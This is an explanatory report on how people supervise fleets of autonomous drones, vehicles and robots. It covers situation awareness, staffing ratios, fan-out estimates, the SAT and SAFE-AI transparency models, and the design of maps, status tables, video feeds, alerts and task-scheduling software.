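# Explanations, status displays and conversational agents for people who supervise robot fleets

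## One person supervising many robots

A fleet supervisor, or operator, oversees several drones, vehicles or ground robots that act on their own, and intervenes when one gets into difficulty. The supervisor is responsible for the robots but does not steer them continuously. Hospitals, warehouses and delivery companies all run such fleets. Because nobody can watch every robot closely all the time, what the supervisor knows depends heavily on what the displays show and whether they explain why a robot is doing something.

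Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, employs people to supervise its drones from remote operations centres in Palo Alto and the Dallas-Fort Worth area. Blanks described the job in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. A pilot works in an office and may handle flights in Virginia or Texas. Software plans each route, the aircraft fly it, and the system runs its own health checks and flags faults. The pilot follows the missions, monitors the weather and other air traffic, and answers alerts. The pilot has no joystick or live camera feed. If a drone needs repositioning on its charging pad, a local ground crew member moves it.

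### Steering, approving and watching

A person is most directly involved with a robot when steering it, which means controlling its movement from moment to moment. Tesla's remote staff can steer the company's cars at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office. Approving is slower and less frequent. The robot's software proposes a route or an action, and the robot waits until a person agrees, which many writers call human-in-the-loop. Wing's pilots use human-on-the-loop supervision, in which the robots decide and act without prior approval while a person watches and may override them.

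US regulators are moving towards writing that last arrangement into law. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed that "flight coordinators" should oversee drone flights directly and intervene if safety required it. Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*, reported that on 10 July 2026 the agency sent the final rule to the White House office that reviews regulations, and that its contents were still not public.

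*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) distinguishes continuous monitoring, where the operator follows the robots' camera feeds for long stretches, from management by exception, where the operator responds to alerts. Many jobs also involve steering the robots. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) presents a mixed-reality headset display for inspecting buildings with drones. The operator can leave a drone to inspect automatically, edit its route's waypoints, or fly it by hand through its camera. Only one drone can be flown by hand at a time, while the rest carry on, return home or hold position. Switching between modes is awkward, partly because of what human-factors researchers call mode error, in which a robot does something the operator didn't expect because the operator was mistaken about its mode.

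### Current ratios of staff to robots

The number of drones one Wing pilot may supervise depends on which approval a flight comes under. *Wing Drone Delivery*, a company presentation from May (Raju, 2026), lists ratios of one pilot to 32 aircraft under the US air-carrier rules, 1:50 in Australia, and 1:100 under the US rules for small drones. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allows one Wing pilot to run up to 100 drones, but flights beyond the pilot's sight may not carry other people's property for payment. The current ratio for delivering customers' groceries in the United States is therefore 1:32. This looks like a permitted maximum, since Raju does not report how many pilots are actually on shift.

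Across approvals and trials, the number of aircraft assigned to one person ranges from three to 100. Zipline (2026), a drone delivery company, lists a 1:100 ratio among its key approvals. DroneXL (2026) reported FAA approvals for one pilot to run four Skydio drones, and described the pilot's workload as the central regulatory question. In *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, Ryan (2026) described a simulation in which one person on the ground supervised three aircraft on instrument-flight routes around San Francisco Bay. The range probably reflects how much each machine leaves to the person, and how bad a mistake would be, more than any fixed limit of human attention.

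The robotaxi company Waymo has published actual staffing figures. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistance agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one agent to 43 cars. These agents respond to requests from cars in confusing situations rather than monitoring the fleet, and the driving software may use or reject their advice. The ratio therefore should not be compared with Wing's as if each agent were watching 43 cars. The software does not always reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal accident investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

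### Situation awareness and workload

Situation awareness is the knowledge that a supervisor has to keep current as events change. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening (level 1), understanding what it means (level 2) and anticipating what comes next (level 3). In a hypothetical hospital with eight delivery robots, the supervisor sees that robot 4 has stopped in a third-floor corridor with 22% of its battery left (level 1). She understands that a parked bed is blocking the corridor and that the robot is carrying blood samples the laboratory is waiting for (level 2). She foresees that unless somebody moves the bed within ten minutes, the samples will be late and the robot will not have enough charge to get back to its dock (level 3). A supervisor can reach level 1 without the others, for example by reading the battery figure without taking in what it means.

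One common way to measure situation awareness is the freeze probe. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Xu and colleagues used. The experimenter stops a simulation unexpectedly, blanks the screens and asks factual questions, such as which robot has the lowest battery, why robot 4 has stopped, or which robot will need help next. The experimenter then marks the answers against the simulator's record and can score each level of situation awareness separately. However, freezing interrupts the task, and the answers depend partly on memory. A supervisor who knows where to find a battery level may fail the question because the screen is blank, though in ordinary work she would look it up.

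Participants can instead rate how well they understood the situation. These ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. But a person who missed an event has no reason to lower their rating for it, so the ratings may measure confidence better than knowledge.

Workload is the mental effort a task demands. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes it as the allocation of limited internal resources to meet external demands. Most experimenters ask people to rate it. The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The Bedford scale is a single ten-point rating of how much spare capacity the person had. The NASA and Wisk simulation used both, along with a measure of situation awareness. Some researchers prefer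 a bodily sign such as pupil diameter, which does not depend on the participant's opinion of her effort.

The two measures should be read together because extra information can raise or lower them. It gives a supervisor more to take in, but it may also reduce her effort if the screen directly shows a fact she would otherwise have to work out. Van de Merwe and colleagues leave both possibilities open and suggest that the design of the display may determine which occurs.

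Xu and colleagues tested their display with six professional pilots and up to 15 simulated drones. The pilots could control and supervise between five and ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. With more drones, their cognitive load rose, and they stopped trying to follow each one and reacted to exceptions instead. A simulator study of six pilots is weak evidence for any particular limit, but the change in strategy is notable. Wing has designed its pilots' job around alerts from the beginning, which is one reason its ratio of one pilot to 32 drones does not contradict the study's range of five to ten.

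A supervisor who answers a probe correctly may still make a bad decision. The hospital supervisor might answer all three questions correctly and then reroute robot 4 via a lift that is out of service. She might accept a poor suggestion from the planning software, because recognising that it is wrong requires her to compare it with what she knows. Or she might act too late. The freeze hides this last problem because the experimenter's question directs her attention to robot 4, whereas in ordinary work she may get no such prompt. Understanding the robots, judging their advice and intervening in time are separate outcomes, so measuring one does not measure the others.

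### Fan-out

Fan-out is an estimate of how many robots one person can handle. In its simple form it needs two quantities. Activity time is how long a robot works usefully before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the supervisor spends on it when it does:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Suppose a robot works for 300 seconds between calls for attention and each call takes 30 seconds. The supervisor can handle 300 ÷ 30 = 10 robots. Now suppose that the display adds an explanation at every call and that reading it takes another 20 seconds. Each interaction lasts 50 seconds, and the estimate falls to 300 ÷ 50 = 6. (If the 300 seconds start only once the supervisor has finished with the robot, both figures go up by one, because she can serve ten or six others before returning to it.)

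By this measure, an explanation that lengthens interactions must also increase activity time if the supervisor is to handle as many robots. With 50-second interactions, supervising ten robots would require an activity time of 500 seconds. An explanation might achieve this by helping the supervisor understand and remove the cause of a stoppage instead of repeatedly restarting the robot. Showing the explanation less often also helps. If only one call in five needs the extra 20 seconds, the average interaction takes 34 seconds and the estimate is a little under nine robots.

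These numbers are optimistic. At ten robots the supervisor has no idle time, since ten 30-second interactions fill the whole 300 seconds, and the arithmetic works only if the robots need her one after another. If each robot instead needs attention a tenth of the time, at random and independently, there is about a 26% chance at any given moment that two or more need her at once, and more may join the queue while one waits. Even assuming independence is generous, because a squall or a network failure can affect most of a fleet in the same minute. The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor needs to recall what a robot was doing before she can help it. It does not distinguish between a ground robot that can safely sit in a corridor and a drone that is running out of battery in the air.

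Outsiders cannot make even the rough calculation for robotaxis. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to say.

### Reliable robots and rare failures

More reliable robots have longer activity times and so, in theory, a higher fan-out, but they also make the supervisor's remaining work harder. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum" in which supervisors become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to intervene effectively as automation becomes more reliable and robust.

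Zhou and colleagues list four factors that predict where an operator supervising robots will shift attention: how visually distinctive a place on the screen is, how strongly the operator expects something to happen there, how valuable it is to look, and how much effort looking takes. Months of uneventful flights lower that expectation, so operators look less often at a robot that almost never fails. Reduced engagement also makes it harder for them to intervene in time when a failure does occur, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. They have to work out what the robot was doing before they can decide how to respond, and they may not have practised the intervention for a long time.

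Alerts help, but they too work less well when faults are rare. Imagine a drone that has a real fault once in 10,000 flights, and an alarm that always catches it but also goes off falsely once in 1,000 flights. Over 10,000 flights, the supervisor gets about eleven alarms, ten of them false. She will reasonably learn to expect that an alarm is false.

Automation bias, a separate problem from inattention, is the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite available evidence against it. For example, a status board may list robot 4 as "delivering normally" while the corridor camera beside it shows the robot stuck behind a bed. A supervisor who sees both and goes by the board is showing automation bias. If she looked at neither, the problem was inattention. The bias can lead her to follow a wrong recommendation or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm. A remedy for inattention,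 such as a louder alert, doesn't help a supervisor who sees the evidence and still trusts the system, and it could make matters worse if the alert is wrong.

### Status information, explanation and transparency

Status information describes what a robot is doing and its condition, including its position, battery, task and faults. The FAA waiver for Wing, for example, requires the control station to show each drone's altitude, position, direction, ground speed, battery condition, distance from the station, and the state of its control link and satellite navigation. The station must also alert the pilot to degraded performance, a lost link, an intrusion, or a drone that leaves its permitted area, but none of these items includes the reason for a drone's behavior or for a problem.

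An explanation states why a robot did, is doing or will do something. For example, "Robot 4: stopped, third floor, battery 22%" is status information, while "Robot 4 is waiting because a bed blocks the corridor and the detour would use more charge than the robot has left" is an explanation. The distinction is less clear in practice, because a supervisor who sees a drone with a low battery turning for home will usually infer the reason herself.

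Transparency is how much a system discloses about its state, reasoning and expected outcomes, so it covers both status displays and explanations. Experimenters usually vary it in levels. Eight of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed took their levels from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which divides this information into goals and state, reasoning, and projected outcomes.

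Van de Merwe and colleagues found that "transparency" has two common, nearly opposite meanings. In remote control, designers may call a system transparent when the operator can see through it, as though no machine stood between her and the distant scene. In supervision, the word more often means that the operator can see what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next. Other researchers use "observability", "explainability", "interpretability" or "predictability" for overlapping ideas. Two experiments on transparency may therefore have tested different things, such as adding a battery gauge or a sentence explaining the robot's reasoning, so comparing their results requires checking what participants saw on their screens.

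## What a supervisor needs to know

A robot can report hundreds of facts about itself, most of which are irrelevant to its supervisor's decisions. To find the relevant ones, human-factors researchers start with those decisions and work out what the supervisor must know to make each one.

### From decisions to information

The usual method for working out what a supervisor needs to know is goal-directed task analysis. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, recommend it for choosing what an AI system should explain. The analyst lists a person's main goals, breaks them into sub-goals, and identifies the decisions each sub-goal requires. For each decision, the analyst lists what the person needs to know at each level of situation awareness.

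Suppose three ground robots read pressure gauges in a chemical plant, each on its own route, and their supervisor has to deliver all the readings by 14:35. One of her sub-goals is to keep every route covered. If a robot leaves its route, she must decide whether to let it carry on, send it back, or give some of its gauges to another robot. She needs to know where it is and which gauges remain (level 1), why it left (level 2) and when it will now finish (level 3). She does not need to know the temperature of its wheel motors, though a maintenance engineer might need mainly that.

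Sanneman and Shah use the example of a planetary rover, overseen jointly by an engineer and a scientist, to show how people's information needs differ. While the rover drives between two sites, the engineer should know its battery level (level 1), how much power the drive will take (level 2), and whether the battery will last through the drive and the scientific work at the second site (level 3). A skilled engineer might work out the level 3 answer herself, but Sanneman and Shah argue that the system should supply it when the calculation is too complex or time is too short. A person supervising a whole fleet will often be short of time.

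What a supervisor needs to know changes from minute to minute, whereas a task analysis produces a fixed list. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people with repeated experience of working with robots. Their fields included mine inspection, surgery and disaster response, according to *Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human-Robot Teams*, a summary by CSIRO, the Australian science agency where most of the researchers work. The resulting framework separates the awareness a person needs at a given moment from the awareness she has. She may need very little while a capable robot works in easy surroundings, and much more when the surroundings become difficult or the robot can do less by itself.

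Senaratne and colleagues describe five kinds of gap between the situation awareness (SA) a person has and the awareness she needs. Her awareness can be lost, late, inaccurate, incomplete or more than she needs. They link these gaps to missed, delayed, faulty and unnecessary actions, and to confusion and overload. Lateness is the easiest to measure. "SA latency" is the time between a robot needing help and the person recognising this, so if a robot gets stuck at 14:05:00 and the supervisor realises at 14:06:30, the latency is 90 seconds. Interviews are good evidence that people run into these gaps at work, but they can't show how often each one occurs or which does the most harm.

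The framework also affects how experimenters should score a freeze probe. A supervisor who cannot recall the battery level of a robot working normally may not have needed to know it. Counting her failure to recall it as an error would penalise her for directing her attention sensibly.

### The SAT model

The most widely used catalogue of what a robot could disclose is the SAT model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sets out the model for "agents", a term that covers both robots and planning software. The model's three levels describe information on an interface. They parallel the levels of situation awareness, which describe what a person knows.

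SAT level 1 covers the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. In the chemical plant, it would include robot 2's location, aisle D, and its destination, gauge 7.

SAT level 2 covers the agent's reasoning, including constraints such as a fuel reserve or a no-fly zone. Chen and colleagues give the example of planning software that passes over the vehicle closest to a target because that vehicle lacks the right equipment. The choice would look odd to an operator who didn't know the reason.

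SAT level 3 is what the agent expects to happen. It covers predicted consequences, the likelihood of success or failure, and the uncertainty of those predictions. Chen and colleagues also include the agent's limitations here, such as how often it makes errors.

The SAT levels need not build on one another, although the model draws on Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person anticipates what will happen by first perceiving and understanding the situation. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action (level 1) and its likely outcome (level 3), without the reasoning (level 2). But experimenters have mostly added the levels cumulatively, so their results provide little evidence of how well a forecast works without the reasoning behind it.

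Chen and colleagues want operators to accept an agent's suggestions when it is right and override them when it is wrong. They therefore do not expect transparency to make people trust an agent more, and disclosing that an agent is unreliable should lower trust in it.

Their treatment of uncertainty is less satisfactory. They put it at level 3 because predictions are uncertain, but a robot can also be unsure about the present, including its own position. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes a display that Selkowitz and colleagues tested for a simulated robot that carries soldiers' supplies. When the robot did not know a hazard's exact current location, the display drew a larger, semi-opaque area around the hazard. It seems more sensible to treat uncertainty as a property that any item can have, at any level.

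People also easily misread uncertainty. Chen and colleagues note that a rise in the probability of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. (The chance of failure falls from one in 20 to one in 100.) They suggest ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, but acknowledge that research has not established which form is best.

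### Two-way communication

The 2014 model covers only what the agent tells the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) extended it into the Dynamic SAT model, which also covers what the person tells the agent and describes how an agent's goals, reasoning and predictions affect one another.

They illustrate this with a vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. Choosing to go to the tree first determines which obstacles matter and what the vehicle predicts will happen. Later, on its way to the sign, it gets stuck in mud. This doesn't match its prediction, so it adopts a new goal of getting out of the mud, which brings new constraints and predictions. An explanation that was correct a minute earlier ("I am going around the obstruction to reach the sign") is now out of date. A supervisor who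 was reading about another robot at the time may still believe it.

The person can change the plan, question the reasoning or correct the prediction. Suppose an agent chooses a route that satisfies three constraints, and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. She can tell the agent to ignore it, but only if the interface has shown her that the agent used it. The agent may also share its assessment of the people it works with. The supply-carrying robot's display, for example, showed the robot's estimate of what the soldiers were doing. Bhaskara traces a similar idea to an earlier model by Lyons, in which a robot communicates its assessment of who is responsible for each task and whether its operator is tired or distressed.

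The two-way part of the model was a proposal, because the experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues reviewed had varied only what agents told people. It also carries the risk that a person will give a robot false information, as a remote agent did in the Waymo school-bus case.

### SAFE-AI

Sanneman and Shah developed SAFE-AI for explaining AI systems in general, including robots and image classifiers. Their level 1 covers what a system did or is doing, and its inputs and outputs. Level 2 covers why it did so and what this means for its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to do something else. They call all three levels explanation, although much of level 1 is what this report calls status information.

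At level 3, Sanneman and Shah distinguish two ways of reasoning about alternatives. In forward simulation, a person asks what would follow from a change, such as what robot 2 would do if she closed aisle D. In backward reasoning, she asks what a desired result would require, such as what would have to change for robot 2 to finish by 14:35. They present these counterfactual cases as an addition to the SAT model's third level, which covers the agent's predictions about what it actually intends to do.

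The two frameworks also place some of the same information at different levels. An agent's goals are at level 1 in Chen and colleagues' SAT model, as part of what the agent is doing, but at level 2 in Sanneman and Shah's SAFE-AI, because a goal can explain an action. Plans are also at level 1 in the SAT model. In SAFE-AI, a plan that planning software has just produced is at level 1, but a plan that a robot is already carrying out is at level 3, because the person can use it to predict what the robot will do next.

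More importantly, the SAT model starts with the agent and lists what it could disclose, while SAFE-AI starts with a person's role and decisions. Sanneman and Shah consider the two complementary. A designer could take a SAT-based interface, select the information each person needs, and add whatever is missing. In fleet supervision, SAFE-AI's starting point helps by giving designers a reason to leave information out. But the analyst has to foresee the supervisor's decisions, and an unusual fault may require information that nobody listed. So it makes sense to keep the wider SAT catalogue available on request, even if the main display shows much less.

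### Why results are hard to pool

These disagreements affect the evidence because many transparency experiments took their levels from the SAT model. If experimenters put the same information at different levels, averaging their "level 3" results may not mean much.

Bhaskara compared what participants saw in five studies. All five studies added the agent's reasoning at the second step. At the third step, three of them added predicted outcomes. Mercado et al. instead added statements of uncertainty, such as not knowing how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, and Wright et al., in their convoy experiments, added when the agent had received its information. Selkowitz et al. and Stowers et al. also showed uncertainty, but as a separate fourth step.

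The definitions of the levels partly overlap, since Chen and colleagues list an agent's "history of past performance" at both level 2 and level 3. The levels can also overlap within a single experiment. According to Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, the lowest-level display for the supply-carrying robot included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to be level 2 information.

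The objection is strongest for the higher levels. If two studies find that adding the third level improved decisions, one may have tested forecasts and the other statements of uncertainty. Comparisons between the first and second levels are safer because all five studies added some kind of reason at the second, though the reasons ranged from a mention of dense fog to a chart of how the agent weighed speed against fuel. Researchers could avoid much of the problem by comparing studies by what the screen showed instead of by level number.

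### Needs that arise with several robots

Designers can apply both frameworks to groups of robots, but their levels describe one agent's state, reasons and prospects at a time. A supervisor with a complete account of each robot would still have to compare the robots.

A supervisor needs to know which robot to help first. Suppose robot A raises an alarm, and then robot B does. A's problem will become irreversible in ten minutes and takes two minutes to fix, while B's will become irreversible in six minutes and takes five to fix. If she works from a list sorted by arrival time, she finishes with A after two minutes and with B after seven, which is a minute too late. If she starts with B, she finishes with it after five minutes and with A after seven, both in time. To choose correctly, she needs estimates of how long each robot can wait and how long each fix will take.

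Software can draw her attention to a robot without giving her those estimates. *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) treats directing attention as part of transparency, and recommends that a survey drone notify its human partner immediately when it detects a specified ground condition. This is reasonable for one drone, but if several send notifications at once, someone still has to prioritize them. *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments* (2025) proposes a score that indicates when a robot is in a complex situation that may need an expert operator. In tests with one robot in a mock disaster site, the score reflected changes in the scene. But a complex scene is not necessarily urgent, and a robot in an empty corridor may be about to run out of power.

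A supervisor also needs to know how a change to one robot's plan affects the others. A detour may take a robot into an aisle that another was about to use, or leave it too little time for a task that a third is waiting on. For teams, Sanneman and Shah recommend interdependence analysis, which identifies what members who depend on each other's work must be able to observe and predict about one another. They suggest adding what each member must understand. Designers could apply this method to robots that share aisles, chargers or deadlines, and have the system tell the supervisor about a change when it affects another robot's work.

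The age of the data matters more when a supervisor is comparing robots. If robots 1 and 3 both show 30% battery, but robot 3's figure is ten minutes old, robot 3 probably has less charge. If a robot is moving at a metre per second, a position that is 40 seconds old could be wrong by 40 metres. But people may not use the age well even when it is displayed. In the first of Wright and colleagues' two convoy experiments, participants made worse route choices when the agent added the age of its report ("1 hour") to its reason for recommending a change ("dense fog ahead"). Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues suspect that the figure was ambiguous, since the fog might have cleared or thickened in that hour. It may be more useful to tell a supervisor what the age implies, such as "robot 3 may already be below its return level".

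Finally, a supervisor needs to know whether a robot's information is correct. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), participants guided a group of robots towards a target and marked hazardous areas that were missing from the robots' map. The robots could follow the map correctly and still drive into danger. Similarly, the explanation "I left the route because something is blocking the aisle" may accurately describe a robot's reasoning even if the aisle is clear. To check, the supervisor needs evidence beyond the explanation, such as a camera image, another robot's readings or a call to someone nearby. Knowing which sensors the robot relied on also helps. Bhaskara repeats Lyons's example of a robot that locates emergencies by combining satellite images with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can discount the robot's conclusions if somebody has compromised the ground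 sensors.

### An inspection robot leaves its route

At 14:05, robot 2 in the chemical plant leaves its planned route while robots 1 and 3 stay on theirs. The table lists what the supervisor needs to know and what each item lets her decide. The times and battery levels are invented.

| Level of situation awareness | Question | Information that answers it | Kind | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
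| 1 | Where is robot 2, and is it working? | In aisle D, off route, battery 46%, no faults; data five seconds old | Status | Whether to investigate or to restore contact first |
| 1 | Do the other robots need help? | Robots 1 and 3 on route, no faults | Status | Whether robot 2 can have her attention now |
| 2 | Why did robot 2 leave its route? | It detected an obstacle in aisle C and chose the shortest way around | Explanation | Whether to treat this as a detour or a navigation fault |
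| 2 | Is there really an obstacle? | Camera image of aisle C, taken at 14:05 | Status | Whether to accept the detour or correct the robot's map and send it back |
| 2 | What does the detour mean for the others? | Robot 3 is due in aisle D at 14:12, and two robots cannot pass there | Status | Whether to hold robot 3 at the entrance |
| 3 | Will all the readings arrive by 14:35? | Robot 2 will finish at 14:39 instead of 14:30 | Forecast | Whether to change the plan or accept a late set |
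| 3 | What if robot 1 takes robot 2's last two gauges? | Robot 2 would finish at 14:33 and robot 1 at 14:30 | Forecast | Whether to reassign the gauges |

Only one of the seven items is an explanation, though another incident would produce a different list. Without that explanation, the supervisor couldn't tell from the status items whether a robot that is "off route, no faults" is taking a sensible detour or has lost track of where it is.

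Status information can also contribute to levels above level 1. Robot 3's schedule is an ordinary fact about its task, but the supervisor can combine it with robot 2's new position to see that the two are about to meet in a narrow aisle. The forecasts describe what will happen without giving a reason, so they are neither status nor explanation. "Robot 2 will finish at 14:39 because the detour adds nine minutes" would be both a forecast and an explanation. The SAT model covers the 14:39 estimate, and SAFE-AI adds counterfactuals such as the question about robot 1.

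*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) separates status from explanation slightly differently. It sorts 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers into six broad categories. One category, which includes status updates, covers information that keeps people aware without directing what they do. Another covers information meant to shape a decision, including alerts and recommendations with reasons. Under that scheme, robot 3's schedule would belong in the first category if it were shown on a status board, and in the second if the software used it to warn the supervisor of the coming conflict.

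The order in which the supervisor gets her answers also matters. If the camera image shows a cloud of steam instead of an obstacle, robot 2 can return to aisle C, the conflict with robot 3 disappears, and both forecasts are wrong. A supervisor who had read the 14:39 estimate first might have reassigned two gauges unnecessarily.

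## Displays that show the state of a fleet

A fleet supervisor usually works from several panels: a map, a status table, video feeds, a task list and alerts. In the chemical plant, the map would show robot 2 in aisle D, the table would show its battery at 46%, and a camera would show the obstacle it drove around. No single panel shows everything the supervisor needs to know, so she has to find the same robot in several of them.

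### Maps

A map shows where robots are in relation to one another and to their surroundings. A supervisor can see that two robots are heading for the same narrow aisle more quickly on a map than she could work it out from a table of positions. A map can also show where the robots are due to go next. In *Multi-Agent Autonomy*, Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues (2021) describe a display that drew each robot's position, goal and planned path. Their team, MARBLE, built it for the Subterranean Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which teams sent robots into tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces to find objects such as mobile phones. Only one person on each team, the human supervisor, could interact with the robots once they had set off.

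Errors in a map are hard to see on the map itself. MARBLE merged maps built by several robots, which works only if the robots' estimates of where they started and which way they were facing agree closely. At the team's first competition event, two robots' maps differed by 3.9 degrees in pitch in the worst case, enough to put the far end of a level 100-metre tunnel almost seven metres too high or too low. At a later event, an alignment error placed a wall from one robot's map across a corridor that another robot could drive along. A supervisor who saw only the merged map would have had little reason to doubt the wall. The team had prepared for such errors by making each robot give priority to its own sensor readings.

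Parts of a map may also be out of date. In later tests of MARBLE's network, telemetry and object reports arrived almost immediately, while pieces of the map arrived later, as bandwidth allowed. The display can therefore show a robot beyond the end of the tunnel mapped on the screen.

### Status tables

A table with a row for each robot is good for comparisons, such as finding the lowest battery, but it gives little sense of where the robots are and grows quickly. Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues (2022), in *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions*, report that CoSTAR, a NASA-led team in the same challenge, had more than 30 sensor readings and statuses to show for each robot, or over 180 for six robots. The team's display gave each robot one coloured overall status, based on its most critical problem, and moved much of the detail into sub-views. This left the supervisor less to scan, but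 a display like this can hide a second fault behind a more serious one.

Designers also have to choose between words and symbols. In *How are your robot friends doing?*, Seo, Young and Irani (2020) had people steer a real robot around an indoor course while keeping track of one or two simulated teammates. Indicators showed each teammate's connection, battery, damage and messages, each at one of three levels. Some versions used two-word labels such as "weak connectivity", some used icons, and some added a cartoon face that summed up the robot's condition. The screen occasionally went blank, and participants had to recall the teammates' states.

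In the first of five small pilot studies, 10 of 15 people preferred icons or faces and the other five preferred text. Of the 10 who preferred icons or faces, seven disliked the faces, mainly because they found them confusing, and seven preferred indicators that did not move. Recall did not differ clearly between the formats in this pilot or in a later one with 10 people, so the preference for icons is weak evidence that they keep people better informed.

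The recall scores probably also depended partly on how the questions were asked. In the last pilot, Seo and colleagues asked six people shorter questions, about one state of one robot, and the participants did worse than random guessing with two of the three formats. A display seems unlikely to have caused that.

### Video feeds

Video lets a supervisor check a robot's report against the scene, for example to see whether an aisle really is blocked. But a camera shows only what it points at, doesn't show why the robot is doing something, and is useful only if somebody looks at the right moment.

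Zhou and colleagues studied where people look when several video feeds are on screen at once. Twelve novices each watched eight minutes of prerecorded video of two robots working in a kitchen, a living room or a hallway. Each robot had a ceiling view, a head camera and a gripper camera, so the screen showed six feeds. An eye tracker recorded each time a viewer looked from one robot to the other.

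To find out what drew people's eyes, the researchers calculated an attraction score for each kind of robot behavior:

attraction score = behavior's share of gaze shifts to the robot ÷ behavior's share of session time

If a robot spends 10% of the session gripping objects and 20% of gaze shifts happen during that time, gripping scores 2. Precise hand movements and goal-directed actions scored above 1, meaning they attracted more looks than expected from their duration. Driving around and standing idle scored below 1. One participant reported being bored when a robot got stuck and paying attention again when it seemed to have found something. A robot that needs help has often stopped moving, so video alone looks like a poor way to notice it.

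People who watched the same scenario looked at similar things. Agreement on which actions drew their gaze, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.24 across all 12 participants and between 0.54 and 0.70 within the groups of four who had watched the same scenario. These figures are exploratory. Each participant saw a different combination of video segments, and having to talk aloud to the robots may have changed where they looked.

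The researchers' software, Attune, also helped each participant explain a sample of their gaze shifts and turned the explanations into a personal attention profile. Designers could eventually use such profiles to adjust a display or a robot's behavior. Participants gave the software a good usability score (75 out of 100) and generally found their profiles helpful, but one could not tell whether replaying the video had helped him remember his reasons or made him "fake remember". The study did not test whether anyone spotted problems sooner, and nobody has yet used a profile to change a display.

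### Task lists and alerts

A task list shows the supervisor what she has to do next but little about the robots. The first version of CoSTAR's list showed the four tasks closest in time. This worked badly as the team added robots, because the number of tasks grew and the supervisor often had to put one off and return to it later. The list also took up a separate part of the interface, so opening it hid the sensor readings she needed for the task.

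Alerts take a supervisor straight to a problem and require none of her attention until they appear. A robot's request for help is one kind of alert. If the designer never wrote an alert for a particular fault, however, she may take silence to mean that all is well. Routine alerts can also make urgent ones easy to miss. FleetScape, the mixed-reality display for drone inspections, plays sounds for warnings, but also when a surface is completed or a drone starts for home or lands. One experienced pilot who tried an early version suggested reporting only the complex errors that a person has to solve.

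### Matching one panel to another

When an alert says that drone 4 has lost its GPS signal, the supervisor has to remember the number, find drone 4 on the map and then find its camera feed. These steps lengthen every intervention and so lower fan-out.

Linking the panels saves some of this time. In FleetScape, a pilot can select a drone on the 3D map, the flat map or the status board, and the control panel shows its camera feed. In an early prototype, Xu and colleagues made the 3D map centre on the selected drone, rotate, zoom in and follow it. Pilots got to the drone faster but complained that they lost track of the rest of the mission, so in the final version the map only centres on the drone and zooms gently. Pilots still had trouble selecting moving drones in crowded parts of the 3D map and had to go back to the status board.

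CoSTAR's supervisor originally had a worse version of this problem, with the robots' health in a web browser and the 3D map in a separate program, RViz, on a second computer with its own keyboard and mouse. For the final, the team put everything into one application.

### How Copilot scheduled the supervisor's work

The new application had three columns. The left column showed each robot's health, the middle one listed its tasks, and the right one held a 3D map. Once the robots were exploring, the supervisor could enlarge the map and shrink the robots' cards to a row at the bottom. A card flashed red if its robot had fallen over, was low on battery or needed help, and clicking it moved the map to that robot.

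The tasks in the middle column came from Copilot, a software assistant. Teams had 30 minutes to set up their robots, and for the final DARPA cut the crew helping the supervisor from nine people to four. Previously, a crew member had told the supervisor what to do next from a paper checklist. Copilot took over this job as follows:

1. The supervisor chooses which robots to deploy, and Copilot creates a standard set of tasks for each one. Every task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come before it. Four robots need about 60 tasks for setup and deployment.
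2. A planner looks for a schedule that meets all these conditions. It plans again every second or two, and also when a task runs late or the supervisor changes her strategy.
3. If no schedule fits, Copilot relaxes some of the time limits, for example by letting setup run a few minutes into the exploration period. In critical cases it notifies the supervisor.
4. Copilot checks that a task's preconditions hold, runs the task and checks the result. If the task fails, Copilot retries it several times before reporting the failure to the supervisor, who can investigate or order another attempt.

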